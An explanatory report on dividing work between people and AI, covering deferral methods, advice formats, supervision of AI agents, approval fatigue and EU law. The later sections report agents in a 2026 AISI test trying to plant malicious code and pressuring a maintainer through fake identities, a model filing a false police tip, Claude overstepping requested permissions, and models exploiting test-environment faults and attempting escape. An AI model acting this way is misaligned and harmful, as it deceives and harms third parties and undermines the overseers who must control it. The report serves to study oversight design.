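Training therefore raises the score of the correct answer in every case, but raises the score of "defer" only in cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each answer's score approaches its probability of being correct divided by 1 + q, where q is the person's chance of being right, and the score of "defer" approaches q/(1 + q).

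Suppose the records on a hard claim make "grant" 55 per cent likely to be correct and "refuse" 45 per cent, while the caseworker has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Dividing each figure by their sum, 1.7, gives scores of 0.32 for "grant", 0.26 for "refuse" and 0.41 for "defer", so the claim goes to the caseworker. On an easy claim, the AI's best answer scores 0.925/1.7 = 0.54, which is higher than the 0.41 for "defer", so the AI decides the claim.

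A simpler method trains the AI on all cases, separately estimates how often the person is right, and compares the person with the AI. Mozannar and Sontag object that this uses some of a limited model's capacity on cases the person will handle anyway. Their joint method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average in tests on artificial data with very simple models.

They also tested the routing method on small photographs, with a simulated annotator whose answers followed labels from real crowdworkers. The annotator alone was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and routing raised this to 96.3 per cent. The AI labelled 52 per cent of the images and got 99.2 per cent of those right. These figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93 per cent of the images it received, less than its overall average, because the AI took the easier ones. The simpler method left 79 per cent of the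 images to the AI and scored 95.1 per cent, no better than the annotator alone.

### When deferral goes wrong

Deferral can't protect the claimant with the holiday pay if the AI is confidently wrong about her. Suppose 60 of the 200 hard claims involve holiday pay, and the AI wrongly refuses all of them with high confidence. The system then treats them as easy, so no caseworker reviews them. Caseworkers get the other 140 hard claims and decide 98 correctly, but the AI would have got 110 of those right. The total falls to 838 correct decisions, 12 fewer than the AI would make alone.

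The office could partly guard against this by also sending caseworkers a random sample of the claims the AI is confident about. In this example, a sample of 100 would contain about seven of the holiday-pay claims. That wouldn't help most of the 60 claimants, but seven similar mistakes might be enough to reveal the pattern.

The office can also misjudge its own staff. If caseworkers get only 50 per cent of the hard claims right instead of 70, routing produces 840 correct decisions, again fewer than the AI alone. Routing helps only if they get more than 55 per cent right. Their average accuracy on ordinary work may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the hardest fifth of claims, and it hides differences between colleagues. Newer papers such as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deal with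 choosing among several experts, including when some are not always available.

Routing can treat groups unfairly even when it improves overall accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on 24,783 tweets, some of them hateful or offensive, with simulated moderators. With one moderator, accuracy rose from 89.5 per cent for the AI alone to about 93 per cent. The AI alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. A second moderator, who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, had a gap of 3 points. When the simpler routing method combined this moderator with the AI, the gap grew to 45 points. The joint method did not reduce such gaps significantly. An office therefore has to check the fairness of the whole arrangement, because checking the AI and the caseworkers separately could miss the problem.

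### Who should hand over the case?

The office could let caseworkers, instead of the system, divide the work by passing the AI any claims they feel unable to handle. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches by having people and an AI system classify images, alone and together. The AI was more accurate than the people. In one arrangement, the AI passed an image to a person when it was uncertain. In another, the person decided for each image whether to classify it or leave it to the AI.

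The team did better than the AI alone only when the AI delegated work to people, and the AI gained even from partners who were poor at the task. According to *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, a summary of a talk about the experiments, people who could hand images to the AI improved on their own scores but still did worse than the AI alone.

Fügener and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of "metaknowledge", or knowing what you know. People misjudged how difficult images were, especially the hard ones, so they kept images they then got wrong. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* reports that participants who received a strategy for delegating tried diligently to follow it but still delegated badly, so dislike of algorithms doesn't explain the result. In theory, delegation by people who judged their own abilities correctly could have outperformed every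 other arrangement.

If caseworkers at the benefits office keep exactly the 200 hard claims and give the AI the rest, the office gets 880 right. If they instead keep 200 claims that only feel manageable, and their judgment is no better than chance, they get 140 of those right and the AI gets 680 of the other 800. The total is 820, fewer than the AI would get right alone, even though people and AI each handle as many claims as in the first case.

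The AI in these experiments only had to be less reliable when it was uncertain. That is a weaker requirement than predicting when the person would be right, which the AI had no special ability to do. An AI system that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers would lose this advantage.

### Replace, assist or leave alone

Instead of handling whole cases, the AI can advise while a person decides. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (*Management Science*, 2025), Fügener, Walzner and Gupta use a model to work out when to use each arrangement if staff time is limited. They checked the model against experimental data in which people classified images with and without AI support. In the best arrangements, the AI classified the relatively easy images alone, advised people on images where the two were about equally good, and left the relatively difficult ones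 to people without advice.

It may seem odd to withhold help from people on the hardest cases. The model explains why. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the person's. Consider only the cases in which one of them would have been right and the other wrong. Fügener and colleagues prove that the AI alone does better than a person with AI advice if:

[a/(1 − a)] ÷ [h/(1 − h)] > share of wrong advice the person ignores ÷ share of right advice the person ignores

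The same model also gives the condition under which advice improves on the person working alone. For the benefits office, with caseworkers who are right 70 per cent of the time, the two conditions are:

| | Easy claims (AI 92.5% right) | Equal claims (AI 70% right) | Hard claims (AI 55% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To beat the AI alone, she must ignore wrong advice | more than 5.3 times as often as right advice | more often than right advice | more than 0.5 times as often as right advice |
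| To beat her own unaided score, she must follow right advice | more than 0.2 times as often as wrong advice | more often than wrong advice | more than 1.9 times as often as wrong advice |

On easy claims, the caseworker would need excellent judgement to improve on the AI. On hard claims, she would need fairly good judgement to avoid being misled by it. Advice is most likely to produce synergy where she and the AI are equally accurate, because she then only has to be slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

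The model assumes that the office can sort the claims correctly beforehand, so confident mistakes are still a problem. It also assumes that the person's accuracy is fixed, although she may get worse at hard claims if she stops practising on easy ones.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If the office does use advice, it can require caseworkers to enter their own decision before the system shows its recommendation. Veterinary radiologists who worked this way agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. That helps or harms depending on the kind of claim. Suppose that answering first makes the caseworker follow less of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice:

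| | Sees advice first | Answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice when she would have been wrong | 80% | 60% |
| Follows wrong advice when she would have been right | 50% | 25% |
| Correct decisions on easy claims | 90% | 85% |
| Correct decisions on hard claims | 67% | 72% |

With these invented figures, answering first lowers her accuracy by about four percentage points on easy claims and raises it by nearly five on hard ones. On hard claims, the AI's advice makes her more accurate than her unaided 70 per cent if she answers first, and less accurate if she doesn't. On easy claims, she does worse than the AI alone either way.

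In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Their 199 online participants used different interfaces. One asked for the person's own decision first, one made people wait for the AI's suggestion, and one showed it only on request. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these interfaces than with ones that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation from the start. However, they rated the most helpful designs worst, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. An office that chooses software by staff preference could therefore easily pick the version with which staff follow the most wrong suggestions.

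There is also evidence for giving advice early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions considerably improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. The trial with 70 doctors also supports early advice.

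Answering first also takes time. A caseworker who has to decide every claim from scratch saves no work by having an AI system. It makes more sense to have her answer first only on claims where her judgement is likely to add something.

### What kind of explanation helps?

An explanation from the AI might help a caseworker spot a bad recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues tested this idea with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

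| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether the explanation accompanying the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.)

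The list of five options did the most to mislead radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. A benefits system that lists five possible reasons for an unexplained payment might have the same effect if the correct one, such as holiday pay, isn't among them.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the AI's mistakes, but their results only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 for the bare diagnosis and 13 for the first choice on the list.

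When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. Radiologists got 94 per cent of these cases right with the reasoning and 96 per cent with the list. A different analysis of all the cases, adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning. The format itself may therefore matter, but its effect is probably smaller than 12.2 points.

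GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so even the best format produced augmentation without synergy. The model's written reasoning may also not describe how it reached its answer. If so, a caseworker who checks each step is checking a plausible argument, which can expose a false claim about the tax records but won't necessarily show why the system went wrong.

### Giving people and AI different steps

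In a fixed split, people and AI judge different questions. At the benefits office, software could collect the tax records and find claims where the figures don't match. A caseworker would then ask the claimant or the employer what the payment was for, and the software would calculate the benefit from the answer. The caseworker and the software would therefore use mostly different information. Splits like this had some of the better results in the pooled experiments, though few studies have compared them with the AI alone.

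Many organisations already divide work between people and AI. Mayer, Schüll and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Hybrids*, interviewed people behind four such systems that the organisations considered successful. At a maker of agricultural machinery, AI searches the company's knowledge base while a technician repairs the machine at the customer's site. Another system predicts where truck drivers will find a parking space, which helps them plan rest stops within the limits on driving hours. The study included only successful systems and did not compare them with people or AI alone, so it shows that dividing work like this can succeed but not how often it does. A comparison with AI alone would hardly make sense for the technician's work, because the search software can't carry out repairs.

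Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose letting AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks and having it criticise people's decisions on complex, high-risk ones. The caseworker, for example, would decide whether to refuse a claim, and the AI would then look for reasons why she might be wrong. They have not tested this framework in an experiment of their own.

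Reassigning the existing steps may not be enough. Malone told MIT Sloan that applying the results of such comparisons involves redesigning the process more than dividing up subtasks. In the benefits office, that might mean asking every claimant what a payment was for before anyone considers a refusal. Turchi and colleagues point out that organisations are slower to adopt systems that require a complete redesign. A technically weaker system that fits the existing routine may do better in practice.

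### What can the system ask the person?

The same caseworker can be a strong or a weak safeguard depending on when the system requires her input. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, and continue with the answer. In their account, the person is the outside source. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and the option to stop the program doesn't count.

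They distinguish three set-ups and illustrate them with a route planner:

| Set-up | Route planner | What the person can catch | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring: the person can only stop the system | Shows one route, which the driver accepts or rejects | A result that is visibly bad, though she can't correct it | The person is tired, trusts the machine too much or doesn't dare to stop it |
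| Endpoint action: the person makes one final decision | Shows several routes, from which the driver chooses | A bad result that she recognises and can replace | The output is unclear or incomplete, time is short, and nobody checks her decision |
| Involved interaction: the system consults the person repeatedly | Asks the driver about destination, timing and stops as it plans | A wrong assumption, before later steps depend on it | Fatigue, unclear roles, or many small questions that hardly affect the result |

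In the benefits office, a supervisor who can only stop the system could block the wrongful refusal, but the claimant would still have no money. A caseworker who makes the final decision could grant the claim if she noticed something odd. If the system instead prompted her to say what the payment was for before counting it as March income, she would have a reason to ring the employer. Repeated consultation has the best chance of catching this error, but only if somebody has designed the system to include that prompt.

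The planner can also make a decision manageable by asking the driver a series of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possible routes, far too many for the driver to read through and choose from in a list at the end.

Chiodo and colleagues use a crash in March 2018 to illustrate that a person's power to intervene may do little to prevent harm. A self-driving Uber car with a human operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, partly because its designers hadn't programmed it to recognise pedestrians outside designated crossings. It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly human reaction time. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds. She could have prevented the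 crash only by noticing the danger without the system's help, after 19 minutes in which she hadn't needed to do anything.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, but they note that it makes the cause of a mistake harder to trace, because each answer affects what the machine does next. The record of questions and answers does make the decision easier to explain. When a person makes only one final decision, their contribution is easier to identify, but most of the process stays hidden.

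Their argument is theoretical, and more consultation does not always improve the result. In the classroom experiment on ordering stock, letting people make the final decision worked better than having them guide the AI every four rounds. The result probably depends on whether the system asks for input when the person knows something useful, which a fixed schedule can't ensure.

### Which designs have beaten AI alone?

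Not every study of these designs includes a comparison with AI alone.

| Design | Comparison with AI alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes uncertain cases to people | Yes, on images | Team did better |
| People pass cases to AI | Yes, on images | Team did worse |
| Learned deferral | Yes, with simulated people | Team did better on tweets |
| Person answers first | Yes, in the trial with 70 doctors | Doctors scored 82%, AI 87% |
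| Interfaces that force thought | No, the main comparisons were with unaided people and other interfaces | People followed fewer wrong suggestions |
| Step-by-step explanations | Yes, in radiology | AI did better |
| Fixed split of steps | In a few experiments | Team often did better |
| Human guidance at fixed intervals | Yes, in one classroom game | Team did slightly worse |

Two designs in the table have outperformed AI alone in tests with real participants, and neither requires a person to redo all of the AI's work. This is encouraging for the benefits office, but the image experiments had known right answers and no consequences for anyone. Nobody has shown that the same designs would find the claimant whose holiday pay looks like undeclared income.

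### What the people at the other end need

Social media companies have long used a form of deferral in which software removes obvious violations and people judge the rest. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) reviews research from several disciplines on this work and identifies 14 factors that influence whether people participate meaningfully in the decisions. Mahlow treats human expertise as necessary for designing, training and introducing the automated tools as well as for judging posts, so choosing which posts to send to people settles only part of the human role.

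A good routing rule also needs enough reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to moderate every kind of content. According to Key4biz's *Meta affida la moderazione dei social all'intelligenza artificiale*, employees told the *Guardian* that the company had cut some review teams by half or even two thirds. They said that the AI often misunderstands irony and local references, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a person to review a removal. These employees may fear for their jobs, which could bias their accounts. If they are right, Meta has fewer people to review the posts that a good routing rule would send them.

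Reviewers also need a way to settle disagreements. Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times, and two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions about whether it broke the rules. Meta had to ask its policy specialists and finally its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions. The deferral rule compares the AI with "the person", but here the answer depends on which person receives the post.

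Finally, routing changes the reviewers' work. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, explains that the cases left for human moderators are often the most complex and distressing. Large platforms frequently outsource this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where people view very disturbing material under precarious conditions. A moderator who used to see a mixture of harmless and horrible posts may now see mostly horrible ones. Her accuracy on the old mixture is weak evidence of how well she will judge the new one after six months, so the company would have to measure her accuracy again on the posts she now receives.

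## Can people supervise AI agents?

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a whole course of action, not one post at a time as a content moderator does. The agent may use tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. At the benefits office, an agent handling a claim might fetch the tax records, write to the employer, calculate the benefit and send the decision letter.

Errors compound over so many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. It will complete a 20-step task correctly 82 per cent of the time, but a 200-step task only 13 per cent of the time. Real agents do better because they correct some of their mistakes, but later steps build on any mistake the agent doesn't notice. If it records the holiday pay as March income in step 3, the claimant will get a refusal even if every later step is correct.

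Some steps also cannot be undone. A caseworker can ignore an agent's wrong recommendation but cannot unsend an e-mail it has sent to the claimant's landlord. Checking the finished work may not reveal a harmful step. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent that writes software can read secret files without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

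The full record of an agent's work is often too long to read. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for working with agents. In tests, the prototype typically logged an event every five seconds. An hour at that pace would produce 720 entries, and someone who spent 15 seconds on each would need three hours to read them.

### Booking a shuttle

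Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks the agent to book her a shuttle to work for the next day. She can step in at five points:

| Stage | What the employee can do | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a plan | Correct the booking link and the pick-up spot | The agent doesn't start |
| The agent works in a browser that she can see | Pause it, take over and choose another seat | The agent carries on |
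| The agent gets stuck | Answer its question | The agent waits |
| The agent is about to pay | Enter her payment details and approve the booking | The agent doesn't pay |
| The agent reports that it has finished | Trace its steps and check the booking | Any mistake stands |

She is in the loop for the plan and the payment, but only on the loop while the agent is browsing.

The software also needs a rule for when to request the employee's approval. Magentic-UI's developers label each kind of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The agent always requests approval before uploading a file and never does before scrolling. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a second AI model decides whether the click needs approval. This is a form of deferral and has the same weakness as before. If the second model confidently misclassifies a payment button as harmless, the employee never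 gets a prompt.

Twelve people tried the prototype in an hour-long study. Half found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, while several wanted to approve payments. One noticed that the agent was taking an aquarium's prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it.

### The case for keeping a person involved

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

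They then consider how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Autonomy can make an agent more helpful and save time, but it also increases risks to privacy, security and safety, partly because developers can build safeguards only against what they foresee. The paper finds no clear benefit in full autonomy but many foreseeable harms.

One example of a useful human check comes from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. Someone who could see only the faulty system's screen couldn't have done this, so the example supports giving people a second source of information as much as it supports keeping them involved.

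The argument is based on a review of products and research, without measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. It also rules out less than the title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that write and run code beyond limits set in advance. Magentic-UI also writes and runs code, but inside a sealed-off part of the computer, so they may well accept it. They want people to keep some control, which leaves open how much and over which steps.

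*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a more practical case for developing human-agent systems before autonomous ones. Agents invent facts, misread vague instructions and can't be legally accountable for harm. A person working with the agent can correct the facts, clarify the instructions and take responsibility. Zou and colleagues therefore want to measure progress by how well agents work with people, not by how independent they are.

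The problems with facts and instructions become less serious as agents improve, and agents have improved a great deal since 2025. The problem of responsibility remains, and a person solves it only if she can change what the agent does.

Zou and colleagues also admit that researchers studying human-agent systems rarely measure how much time and effort the person puts in. They add that researchers often use an AI model to play the person, although such a model doesn't vary as real people do.

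### Experiments with agents that can ask for help

Mozannar and colleagues tested their agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks that can require searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. An AI model always played the user. In one test, the simulated user was a stronger model than the agent's. In another, it was the same model as the agent's but had a person's written plan for solving the task.

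In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) recruited 99 people for 150 sessions in which they worked with an agent to plan trips, analyse data or summarise earlier research. The participants then compared the results with what the agent produced alone from the same initial request.

| Task | Who played the person | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA questions | A stronger AI model | 42.6% correct, against 30.3% for the agent alone |
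| GAIA questions | An AI model with a written plan | 51.9% correct, against 30.3% for the agent alone |
| Planning a trip | Real people | Better than the agent alone in 86% of sessions |
| Analysing data | Real people | Better than the agent alone in 74% of sessions |
| Summarising research | Real people | Better than the agent alone in 66% of sessions |

In the GAIA test with the written plan, the agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that a little advice helps a lot. But much of the gain could have come from the simulated user answering questions itself, because it gave the final answer whenever the agent failed to give one. This happened in 18 per cent of the tasks, or about 29, while the total gain was about 35 correct answers. Real people who do GAIA tasks by themselves get 92 per cent right, so working with the agent in this way might save them work but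 wouldn't give them better answers.

The results with real people are more convincing, but they mainly show that asking people what they want helps. The agent working alone had only the first request, so it couldn't know that a traveller hated early flights unless she had mentioned it there. Users may also have favoured a plan they had helped make. The experiment didn't test whether people would stop an agent from doing something harmful.

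Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with an AI model playing the person. With GPT-4o, the agent alone delivered a travel plan in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent when it had a simulated partner, because the two sometimes ran out of steps. The finished plans scored higher with a partner, at 0.67 out of 1 compared with 0.59. If undelivered plans count as zero, though, the agent alone did slightly better, with 0.52 against 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent and its partner did better by the same measure, with 0.64 against 0.57 for the agent alone. Real people always ended up with a finished result because they made sure the agent completed the task.

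The agents were often poor at keeping people informed. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of the sessions with real people. For example, an agent might not mention that it had finished, or might summarise its work inadequately. This matters for supervision because few people will read the full record if there is a summary.

### Approval fatigue

In August 2026, two of the researchers who had argued against full autonomy published a much less hopeful account of human control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) still treats oversight as essential but argues that today's agents make it very hard to do well. Users must judge a stream of permission requests while trying to finish their own work. After a while they stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue.

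*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent for programmers, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to see whether people pay attention to these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands past "auto mode", a check that uses AI to block risky actions.

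| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review would have raised its catch rate to 89.6 per cent. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

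Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it sells the agent and wants it to run longer without interruption. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, so its false override rate is unknown. But even if programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half.

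In mid-August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent takes most actions without human involvement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

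Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use, which may give people more chances to see something go wrong, doesn't fully explain it.

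People who turn off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). This can work for a task that goes wrong slowly, but it can't prevent harm from a single command that takes effect at once.

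### Mistaking the plan for the work

People pay more attention to an agent's plan than to its individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. This is sensible, because a plan is short and correcting it early saves work. Reviewing the plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it work. Several judged the work by the quality of the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Some also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

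These shortcuts are understandable. The developers found code they hadn't written slow to read, and they had to review it again after each fix in case the agent had changed something else. If they noticed a problem while the agent was working, their attempts to correct it often failed, so one developer stopped the agent, rewrote the instructions and started again.

Some developers supervised agents more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues would ask how it worked, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. In the larger survey, however, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported that, for six of seven types of action, they approved the agent's actions without close review more often than other developers did.

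### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue and that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, Bainbridge's ironies of automation apply to agents too, so supervising an agent erodes the skills needed to supervise it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

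The evidence for short-term fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. The testers' falling catch rate is consistent with attention fading during a session, but it can't show whether someone becomes a worse programmer after a year with an agent. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are changing.

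Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers make agents ask for approval less often and make each request harder to approve without thought. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, while software checks anything that doesn't require judgement. Before an important step, the user might have to record her own decision or state the assumptions behind her approval.

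Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and regularly have them do the work without AI. They should choose reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving the output, and drop targets that reward speed. They can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

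Anthropic's figures suggest that breaks alone won't be enough. Even if a break fully restored the testers' attention, they would presumably return to blocking only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts may help more, because users could then spend several minutes on each one. But Anthropic's study didn't test rare, carefully designed prompts, so its results don't show how well people would handle them.

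### Two incidents in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them for cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately gives the models access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters for these tests. During a test in July 2026, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that they tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer stopped the code.

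The maintainer's check had several advantages over an approval prompt. The code could not enter the project unless the maintainer accepted it. The maintainer was also independent of the test and wasn't relying on the agent to get a job done. But the agents had tried to manipulate this check, and a busier or more trusting maintainer might have given in.

The people running the test were slower to notice. AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it detected unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. Nobody had to read everything the agents had written to find it.

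In the other incident, in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published that October, describes how its models acted on real websites without anyone intending it. Fortune reported the same month that the tip ended up as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

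In this case, people reviewed the agent's action too late to prevent it. A record of the agent's steps can help a company understand what happened, but it can't undo a tip the police have already received. If detectives had followed up on the tip, they could have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person before learning it was false.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

An agent can't leak a file it can't open, even if its supervisor is tired. Magentic-UI runs its agents in sealed-off containers and gives them a separate browser without the user's saved logins. The user can also list the websites the agents may visit, and the agents must ask before visiting any others.

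Organisations can also limit the permissions of the accounts that agents use. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant full administrative control instead. Auto mode caught the mistake. If Claude's own account had lacked permission to grant such control, the attempt would have failed even without that check.

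Anthropic has removed quick approval for some actions. Auto mode should never let the agent send code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Restrictions can fail too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models used faults in how Anthropic had set up its closed test environments, although no outside system was compromised. Anthropic has added software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. That person doesn't have to watch for hours, because the software has already stopped the agent when the alert arrives. After the incidents it reported in October, Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

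Developers seem to want limits like these. Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents whose actions people could restrict, observe or reverse. But only 53 per cent of the developers said they restricted their agents' access, and 20 per cent said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

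Being able to undo an agent's action is particularly useful when a person can't react in time to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 points out that when agents act autonomously, people have less opportunity to intervene before a failure causes harm. A delay before an action takes effect can restore some of that opportunity.

The benefits office could let its agent read tax records and draft letters, but not change records or send refusals. Its mail system could hold each refusal for three days and automatically message the claimant to find out what the disputed payment was for. A reply would stop the letter and send the claim to a caseworker. The woman with the holiday pay would have a chance to correct the mistake even if no caseworker had noticed it. She would still need to see and understand the message, so the office would also need a way to reach people who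 don't reply.

Every restriction also makes the agent less useful. An agent that can't spend money can't book the shuttle. But the employee could give it a prepaid card with only enough money for one ride. Then, if it booked the wrong shuttle and she approved the payment without looking, she would lose only the fare.

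## What does the law require of human reviewers, and does it work?

The benefits office could restrict its agent's permissions or delay its letters without any law requiring it to. Lawmakers have mostly relied on people instead, either by restricting decisions that a machine makes by itself or by allowing the machine but requiring somebody who can oversee it. The European Union does the first in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the second in its AI Act of 2024.

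### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. Article 22 covers software that follows fixed rules as well as AI.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22, although worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore break it even if the person affected never complains.

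There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision to a machine if:

- this is necessary for a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or
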